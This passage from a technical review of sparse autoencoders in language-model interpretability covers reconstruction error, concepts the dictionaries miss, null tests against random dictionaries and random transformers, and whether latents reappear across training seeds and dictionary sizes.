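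Newer open dictionaries are hard to compare with that 2024 result because their developers report the rise in loss without converting it. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They found that explained variance was about the same for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but replacing the residual stream raised the loss more. This makes sense because replacing one block's output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

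*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ordering in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, where dictionaries for attention outputs tended to do the most damage. In the same study, doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 generally reduced the damage but barely changed explained variance, so neither measure can replace the other. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

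Even the rise in loss can miss changes in the model's predictions, because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the model gives that token 50%, a second token 40% and a third 10%. If the reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities, the loss on this token stays the same. Researchers therefore also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens before and after. It is zero when no probability changes and about 0.42 in this example.

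McDougall and colleagues further trained some of their dictionaries to keep the KL divergence low as well as to reconstruct activations. This targets the damage directly, but the effects on later layers are then no longer an independent check on the dictionary, so good predictions are weaker evidence that it has found the variables the model uses.

### Is the remainder just noise?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared reconstruction error with random noise by replacing a model's activations either with their reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. According to Claflin, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The effects should have been about equal if the reconstruction error were meaningless noise, and Gurnee called the errors pathological.

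Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied that the random points were a poor comparison. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary almost entirely within 100 of them. About 90% of a random error's squared length then lies in the other 900, which later layers may largely ignore. An SAE's error is the difference between a real activation and the SAE's approximation of it, so it probably lies mostly within the 100.

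A fairer baseline moves the activation along the difference between two real activations. Compared with this baseline, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this choice of baseline, since it found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes towards real activations than to changes in random directions.

The reply seems right, but it isn't very reassuring. It means the errors are about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size, so we have no reason to treat the missing 15% or 35% of the variance as less important than the rest.

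A dictionary may also miss something about how latents combine. The same study of synthetic activations built them from SAE latents. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the model's output. The synthetic ones lacked these plateaus, even when the researchers matched statistical and geometric properties of the latents.

Claflin argues that SAEs miss the way concepts interact. For example, "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis". To capture this, Claflin added a component that predicts the reconstruction error from the active latents and the products of pairs of them. With this component, the SAE's errors did 2.1 times as much damage as random errors, down from about 3 times. But nearly all of the improvement came from the linear part, which only adjusts the direction that each latent adds. The comparison also used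 random errors, the baseline that Lee and Heimersheim had criticised.

### Splitting the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to find out what the error consists of by predicting it from the activation. Each feature the SAE failed to learn still adds a fixed direction to the activation, so a linear map should recover much of the error these features cause. Error that comes from how the SAE switches features on and off should be harder to recover this way.

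The researchers fitted the linear maps on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, then tested them on the rest. Depending on the dictionary and the layer, the maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vectors. They predicted the size of the error better, usually explaining 70% to 95% of its variation. The researchers also checked that the maps were not just correcting for some SAEs' tendency to underestimate how strongly latents are present.

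In the middle layers, with L0 held fixed, larger dictionaries had less linearly predictable error but about the same amount of unpredictable error. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the SAE for the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and had latents that were harder to interpret. This suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn than the predictable part does. The published version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* also postulates an "introduced error", which the SAE itself creates.

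If that is right, explained variance somewhat overstates how much of the model's structure is missing. But both parts of the error raised the model's loss in proportion to their size, so both matter to anyone who relies on the reconstruction. A better encoder would not obviously help, because when the researchers searched for a better set of active latents for each activation, the unpredictable error fell only very slightly.

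Gao and colleagues had already seen signs that size alone would not be enough. They fitted a formula for the unexplained share of variance in GPT-4's activations as a function of the number of latents n and the number active k:

unexplained share = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't depend on n, so a larger dictionary can reduce the unexplained share only so far. With 128 latents active, the formula gives a share of about 28% for a dictionary of 1 million latents, 23% for one of 16 million, and never less than 18%. Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise.

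This floor is an extrapolation, and it must eventually fail as dictionaries grow. The same group pointed out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent, without explaining any of them.

### The missing London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues looked for gaps differently, by checking whether their dictionaries had latents for things that Claude 3 Sonnet could give correct information about. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of the 32.

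The search for each concept covered only the five latents that were most active on the last token when the model was run on the concept's name. Sonnet then wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. This procedure would miss a latent that ranked below fifth or had a bad description, so the true share of concepts with a matching latent could be somewhat higher.

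Whether a concept has a latent seems to depend mainly on how often the concept appears in text. The researchers repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Common elements almost always had a latent, while rare ones usually did not. Across the three dictionaries, a concept was as likely as not to have a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens.

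Dictionaries leave out rare concepts because of how they are trained. A latent lowers the average training loss by the amount it reduces the loss each time it is useful, multiplied by how often that happens. Suppose a latent for a rare borough would reduce the squared error by 1 on one token in ten million, while splitting a common latent into two more precise ones would reduce it by only 0.01 on one token in a thousand. The split would lower the average loss 100 times as much. The largest dictionary had eleven latents for San Francisco where the smallest had one, but it still lacked latents for many boroughs.

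Larger dictionaries also capture new concepts. For example, the two larger ones had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. But covering every concept this way would take an enormous amount of compute. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents. They expect training data to grow in proportion to the number of latents, in which case compute would grow with the square of that number. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute.

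Gao and colleagues found that the data needed grows more slowly, which would reduce this figure to about 1,500 times, though they noted that the trend cannot continue indefinitely. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet has. They estimated that finding all of them, at every layer, would take much more compute than training the model took. They also wondered whether "all the features" was the right way to frame the question.

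Training a dictionary for one subject takes fewer resources than trying to cover everything. Text about London would mention each borough far more often, so a dictionary trained on it would be more likely to learn a latent for each one. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that specialised sampling of the training data improves access to rare concepts, as does a training loss that gives extra weight to badly reconstructed examples. But a subject-specific dictionary helps only if the researcher already suspects what is missing, and part of the method's appeal was that it was supposed to find concepts nobody had thought to look for.

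A dictionary can also miss concepts that are common. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". It describes "feature occlusion", in which a concept that affects the model's answer gets no latent because other concepts have slightly larger magnitudes. More examples would not obviously fix this, since it can happen even when the concept is present in every sentence.

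### When no latent turns up

Sonnet's knowledge of the boroughs shows that a missing latent is poor evidence that the model lacks a concept. The reconstruction may still contain the information, spread over several latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A more specific latent may also have absorbed the concept, as in the "short" and "starts with S" example. Or the information may be in the reconstruction error. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that this error carries a non-trivial share of the causal influence in circuits built from latents, especially on rare or complex prompts. For the same reasons, someone checking a model for deception can't rule it out just by finding that no latent labelled "deception" is active.

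A missing latent is more informative when the concept is common. If a concept appears far more often than the dictionary's threshold and a careful search still finds no latent, the model may not represent it as a single strong direction at that layer. But occlusion or absorption could also explain the missing latent, and the model could represent the concept at another layer or as a curved shape that the SAE has split.

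When no latent matches a concept, simple classifiers can help explain why. If a classifier trained on the original activations can detect the concept but one trained on the dictionary's reconstructions can't, the dictionary has probably lost it. If both can, the reconstructions preserve the information even though no single latent represents it. If neither can, the concept may be absent at that layer, or the model may represent it in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

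## Would the usual evidence look the same if the features were random?

Most of the evidence that dictionaries find real features consists of scores. Reconstructions are close to the original activations, labels predict when latents are active, a few latents are enough to detect a concept, and swapping latents changes a model's answers. A high score supports the claim only if the score would have been lower without real features to find. Researchers check this with a null test, computing the same score in a case where they have reason to think the features are missing.

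Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the comparison:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(score | features found) / P(score | features not found)

Suppose 90% of dictionaries that have found real features get a label score above 0.85. If only 10% of other dictionaries score that high, such a score makes the odds that a dictionary has found real features nine times as high. If 80% do, it makes the odds only 1.125 times as high. The score is then very weak evidence of real features, though the dictionary may still have found them.

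Features can be missing because the dictionary failed to find them, because it learned nothing from the activations, or because the model itself learned nothing from text. Researchers have tried to construct each of these cases, and much of the disagreement is about whether they succeeded.

### Synthetic data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features in their synthetic test because they had placed all 3,200 of them in a 100-dimensional space. They measured recovery with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a feature as found if its similarity to any latent's direction was above 0.8. A match this close would almost never happen by chance, since the closest of 3,200 random directions in that space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.35.

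The test had two versions. In the easier one, each feature was active on one sample in 160, and a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs were BatchTopK, which keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch instead of for each sample; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent; and a Matryoshka SAE. They explained about 67% of the variance, which would usually pass for a fairly good reconstruction, but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200.

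The recovery rates mentioned earlier (43% for TopK and 7 to 9% for the others) come from the harder version, in which some features were active on one sample in 16 and others on one in about 316,000.

TopK's near-perfect result in the easier version shows that the features could be found. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active latents makes training less likely to settle on an alternative description. But BatchTopK, which enforces the same limit on average, did far worse, so the outcome may depend on fine details of training.

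The test may also have packed features more tightly than real activations do. By a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, working out which k of N known directions are active takes roughly 2k ln(N/k) dimensions. The test had 20 active features out of 3,200, which would take about 200 dimensions, twice as many as it had. One of the group's dictionaries for Google's Gemma-2-2B has 160 active features out of 73,728, which would take about 1,960 dimensions, and the model has 2,304. The Gemma estimate assumes that the dictionary is about as large as the set of real features, and nobody knows whether it is.

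A less crowded test gave better results, though still not good ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) put 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tended to occur together, and some could occur only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog". The SAEs had 4,096 latents, on the grounds that real dictionaries are also smaller than the set of features they are meant to cover.

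Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best and scored it by F1, which is 1 for a detector with no false alarms or misses. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while supervised classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.974. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions raised these SAEs' explained variance but worsened their recovery.

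The two groups disagree about which designs work. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the average similarity between features and their nearest latents, at 20 active latents, was lowest for the Matryoshka SAE (0.31) and highest for TopK (0.64). In a later study on the same data, Chanin reports values between 0.56 and 0.79 on a related measure for nearly all trained SAEs. So the 7 to 9% figure shouldn't be taken as typical of SAEs. Both groups found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well but recover the features poorly, even when the activations really are sums of a few directions.

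### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the features behind real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues built dictionaries they expected to miss those features. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B with one part held at or near its random starting values. With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction, and the encoder learns when to activate it. With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, and training sets only the thresholds and the latents' directions. With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

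The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, at layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent to detect a property such as sentiment or profession. Guessing would score 0.5. "Editing" is the RAVEL score for changing one fact about an entity without changing others.

| Dictionary | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
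|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

To test interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model label 200 latents from each Gemma dictionary, then use the labels to tell passages that activated a latent from passages that didn't. The fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. They concluded that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on the standard scores.

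"Match" is too strong for much of the table. The group made 30 comparisons on each score across designs, layers and models. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. Each dictionary had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the scores are equal. The gap in probing also tends to widen when the classifier can use five latents. With five latents in Gemma's layer 12, the fully trained SAE scored 0.85, the frozen decoder 0.80 and the soft-frozen one 0.72.

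Some of the agreement arises because no dictionary in Llama or in layer 19 of Gemma, including the fully trained one, edited much better than an edit that did nothing. Such an edit would get an editing score of about 0.5, because it would leave all the other facts unchanged. Only layer 12 of Gemma gives a meaningful comparison. There, the frozen decoder lost most of the fully trained dictionary's advantage over doing nothing, but the soft-frozen decoder lost none of it.

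That makes the soft-frozen decoder the most important baseline, and it is less random than it sounds. If r is a latent's random starting direction, its final direction at the limit of what the rule allows is

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r and u have length 1 and are at right angles, so that d also has length 1 (0.64 + 0.36 = 1). Training is free to choose u. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 1/√2304, or 0.02, with any particular feature. If training points u along that feature, the similarity rises to about 0.6, nearly 30 times as much.

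Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This practically rules out a latent that points within that distance of the feature's own direction, but latents could still have learned a lot about the feature. When the group tried a stricter limit of 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68. Even that limit allows a learned component of length √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31, which is 15 times the typical chance similarity.

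Still, the result is a problem for the view that latents are the model's variables. At a similarity of 0.6, only 36% of the direction's squared length lies along the feature. If a fully trained dictionary had found the right directions, and the editing test depended on having them, that dictionary should have done clearly better than one whose directions were this far off.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also learn "lazily". After 5% of training, most directions in one JumpReLU dictionary had barely moved, yet the dictionary already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. They propose that the encoder mainly learns to select useful combinations from many nearly random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

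### What happens when everything is random

The frozen decoder is also a flawed null test because its encoder is fully trained. The encoder alone determines when a latent is active, so a score based only on when latents are active doesn't measure the decoder's directions. A random decoder can affect such a score only by changing what the encoder learns.

Chanin showed this with a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. In one version, he shuffled the directions among the latents, so that each latent was active on the same tokens as before but added another latent's direction. In another, he randomized both the encoder and the decoder and set a threshold that kept the average number of active latents the same.

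| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Predicting activity from labels | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing one fact (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The last row describes a test in which a classifier has learned to guess someone's profession from their gender, and the experimenter tries to stop this by removing the latents most associated with gender.

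Shuffling left the first two scores unchanged within their margin of error, so those scores are not evidence that a latent's direction is correct. Every score fell when nothing in the dictionary was learned, so the scores do respond to learning. But a random dictionary still does surprisingly well on some of them. Taking 0.5 as the score for guessing, the random SAE kept about two thirds of the original SAE's advantage over guessing at detecting concepts. With 16,000 latents to choose from, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance.

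The random SAE did much worse at editing than Korznikov and colleagues' partly random ones, probably because at least one half of each partly random dictionary could adapt to the other. RAVEL's mask can also replace any number of latents, so an edit to facts about cities can succeed with units that mean little individually if together they describe the activation well. This fits the earlier finding that ordinary neurons do about as well as SAE latents on such tests.

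### Transformers with random weights

The other way to build a null test is to train the dictionary as usual, but on a model stripped of what it has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of random counterpart.

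The simplest counterpart was the model before any training. For the second, they replaced the weights in every matrix with random noise that had the same mean and variance as that matrix's trained weights. The third was the same except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens.

They also ran a control that removed the structure of the text. They kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token appeared. The word "security" would therefore enter the model as a different vector at each occurrence, so a latent would have nothing consistent to respond to.

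For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 latents and used the labels to judge which tokens activated them. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models. In the smallest models, the trained version had better label scores, which fits what Bricken and colleagues saw in 2023 in a one-layer model with random weights.

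The random models had one thing in common with the trained one. Each token still entered as the same vector every time, and random weights don't destroy this information. If an activation x is a sum of feature directions vᵢ with strengths zᵢ, as in the linear representation hypothesis, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wv₁) + z₂(Wv₂) + … + zₙ(Wvₙ)

Multiplying by W changes the directions but not the strengths, which stay just as sparse. An SAE trained after the multiplication could find the same features as one trained before it, as long as W doesn't collapse their directions together. Real transformers also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU. The output was easier to describe sparsely than the input, even when the input was Gaussian noise. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the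 architecture, though Heap and colleagues left open how much.

Individual latents help explain the result. One latent in layer 20 of a random model was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", in "Tony Stark" and in the name of a lighting company. Another was active on "Christian" in "Hans Christian Andersen" and in a passage about Christian leaders. These latents track a real property of the text, which is the token the model has just read. A label such as "the token Stark" would be correct and easy to test.

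To measure how common such latents are, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activity:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples that falls on token i. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1.

This measure did separate the models. In the trained model, entropy rose from early to late layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't show this rise. The control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone doesn't indicate abstraction. Entropy was more informative when combined with the label scores. In the random models, labels tended to work worse for latents that covered more tokens. Only the trained model had latents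 that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

Several researchers made the same point when the first version of the study appeared. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter wrote that single-token latents are the easiest kind to label, which would explain the similar scores. The commenter also quoted Bricken and colleagues, who had found many single-token latents in their random one-layer model but couldn't make much sense of the others.

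The results from random transformers show that a high average label score is no evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned. But a random transformer still contains information about its input, so these results don't show that SAEs produce convincing latents from nothing. When the control removed the consistent link between tokens and vectors, label scores fell to roughly chance.

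### Tests that do separate trained from random

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs trained on real models may well find meaningful features. This caution seems right, because if trained and random dictionaries get similar scores, the score is weak evidence for either side. But a large part of the published evidence that latents are the model's own variables consists of these average scores, so that claim has much less support than it seemed to have.

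Better evidence would come from properties that a network can't simply pass along from its input, such as the positions of pieces in a board game. In a transcript of a chess game, each token gives part of a move, but which piece stands on a given square can depend on many earlier moves. A model has to work this out, and the experimenter can check it against the actual board. Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen and others found SAEs considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They caution that chess differs from language, where useful concepts are usually rare and so suit a sparse dictionary. In chess, an important concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare.

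In computer vision, researchers can change one property of the input directly. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird whose belly is plain in one and striped in the other. They used human annotations to find the latent or group of latents that best matched each attribute. Then they checked whether changing the belly from plain to striped activated the latents for "striped belly" and deactivated those for "plain belly".

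Of the scores Klotz and colleagues tested, only this one and the matching score reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. They also subtract an untrained SAE's matching score when they compare dictionaries, because a larger dictionary gets better matches by chance. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but often did worse when the images changed. Because the comparison is between trained and untrained SAEs, it shows that the dictionary learned something about the vision model's output, but not how the vision model uses what the dictionary learned.

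Null tests can also help researchers set a threshold. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the model's own dimensions, without an SAE, and scores them on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Trained models averaged between 0.76 and 0.84, and random ones between 0.60 and 0.68. With a cut-off of 0.75, none of 175 features passed in the random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 passed in the random version of Mistral 7B. The random models' average scores would have met a cut-off of 0.6, even though 0.6 is above chance.

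Some popular scores fail to measure dictionary quality even when no random model is involved. Chanin compared benchmark scores on synthetic data with how well each SAE had recovered the known features. Accuracy at detecting concepts from a few latents tracked recovery reasonably well, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. But a classifier that could use 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, so this version of the test couldn't distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

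The test of removing a misleading cue did worse. In its usual form, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed instead of the usual 10, dictionaries that recovered the features better tended to score lower. Chanin could not check label scores or RAVEL this way, because both need real language.

Another test is to retrain the SAE from a different random seed and check whether the same latents return. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs trained on a random version of GPT-2 also got high label scores, but their latents did not reappear after retraining. This test also needs a comparison with random directions, since two large sets of them will contain some similar pairs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while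 the similarity between two runs' directions is still within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give.

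## Is there one set of features to find, or many equally good ones?

If a latent corresponds to a variable in the model, a second dictionary trained on the same activations should contain it too. If it doesn't, both dictionaries may be incomplete, each covering a different part of one long list of real features. Or they may divide the same activity in different ways, like the two dictionaries in the earlier two-dimensional example. In that case, at least some of the latents are products of the dictionary rather than variables in the model.

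Agreement between dictionaries is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the two-dimensional example, the L1 penalty favours a latent for "both" wherever training starts, so every retrained dictionary could contain it even if the model has no such variable.

### Retraining with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so they matched latents between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

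This threshold is fairly lenient, since two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. Still, two random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, one of the models studied, would almost never be that close.

Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for one of that model's MLPs shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

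Some of the unmatched latents had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.10 and was active on fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs give a useful decomposition of the activations, not a universal list of the features the model uses. But their result is also compatible with incomplete dictionaries, since the Supreme Court latent could be a real feature that the second run missed.

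In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2 to see which latents return. For each latent, they calculated a reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. This is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because these dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

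About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones.

To compare the two groups' effects, the researchers removed randomly chosen latents from the reconstruction and gave the result back to GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. At these averages, the unstable set would account for more activations. Yet removing it reduced explained variance only slightly and changed GPT-2's loss modestly, while removing the stable set had a much larger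 effect. The latents that depend on the seed therefore seem to matter less to the model's predictions, at least individually.

### Different axes for the same space

Unstable latents may still describe something real as a group. Suppose part of an activation can point in any direction within a plane. A dictionary can cover the plane with three latents 120 degrees apart, using at most two at a time. Another dictionary can use the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Each latent in the first dictionary then has a similarity of only 0.5 to its nearest neighbours in the second, so none of them match, although the two sets cover the plane equally well.

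Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They took the unstable directions from one dictionary and found the axes along which these directions varied most. The same axes accurately described the unstable directions in other dictionaries. But by the researchers' measure of effective dimension, the unstable directions filled 59 to 65% of the activation space, or roughly 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The shared region is so large that knowing a latent lies in it doesn't narrow down what the latent represents very much.

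Their experiment with artificial data shows the mechanism more clearly. They placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane, then trained TopK dictionaries from several seeds. Latents for the 80 features reappeared across seeds almost every time and closely matched the true directions, while those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way, but their test shows that a latent can fail to reappear even when it reflects real structure. The curved features discussed earlier could cause the same problem, since an SAE can divide a curve in many places.

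The design of the SAE also affects stability. The table gives some of the group's results for the same layer of GPT-2.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between training runs with an L1 penalty, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 reported that over 90% of latents reappeared when the dictionaries were retrained. A penalty that consistently favours the same combinations of features would also produce stable latents, so this agreement doesn't show that the L1 penalty finds the model's features most reliably. The L1 dictionary also explains the least variance in the table.

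Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling the latents from several runs, keeping the ones most likely to reappear, and briefly training the result. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary of the same size. However, the extra training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

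### Does more data settle it?

Short training seems to explain only some of the differences between dictionaries trained with different seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for GPT-2 dictionaries from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, even 5 million tokens gave reconstructions close to the reference dictionary's. But by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, a BatchTopK dictionary shared only 2% of its latents with the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. With an L1 penalty, the share rose from 28% at 5 million tokens to 47% at 50 million.

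These figures may overstate how far the data alone determine the latents. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be unlikely unless the two runs had the same starting point. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between those dictionaries could also partly reflect a shared start.

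Ghosh and colleagues also proved that more data would make two dictionaries agree if training comes close to the lowest possible loss and if all the dictionaries that achieve this loss contain the same latents, apart from their order. But the second condition is the point in dispute. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data will give a more accurate estimate of the loss but no reason to prefer one of them.

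### Larger dictionaries

Researchers also choose the number of latents, which affects how finely the dictionary divides concepts as well as how many it covers. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one latent that was active on base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

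In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues asked whether larger dictionaries merely split what smaller ones already contain. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and compared them using a method they call stitching. For each latent in a larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in a smaller one. They classed the latent as novel if the similarity was below 0.7, and otherwise as a reconstruction latent, meaning the smaller dictionary already represented similar information.

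They then tested the classification by adding latents to the smaller dictionary one at a time. A latent with new information should reduce the reconstruction error, while a redundant one should increase it because the dictionary would then add the same thing twice. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account by Bussmann and Leask, reports the results for dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. Adding the latents reduced the error for 628 of the 657 novel latents and increased it for 598 of the 879 reconstruction latents.

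For example, the larger dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller dictionary was for words like "suggest" and "note", with a similarity of only 0.35. The smaller dictionary also did unusually badly on text where the "make sure" latent was active, so it lacked something the larger one had captured.

Leask and colleagues needed a different operation for the reconstruction latents. They linked each one to every latent in the smaller dictionary with a similarity above 0.7, then swapped whole linked groups. On average, swapping reduced the number of active latents, while adding novel latents had increased it. By doing both, they could move gradually from one dictionary to the next.

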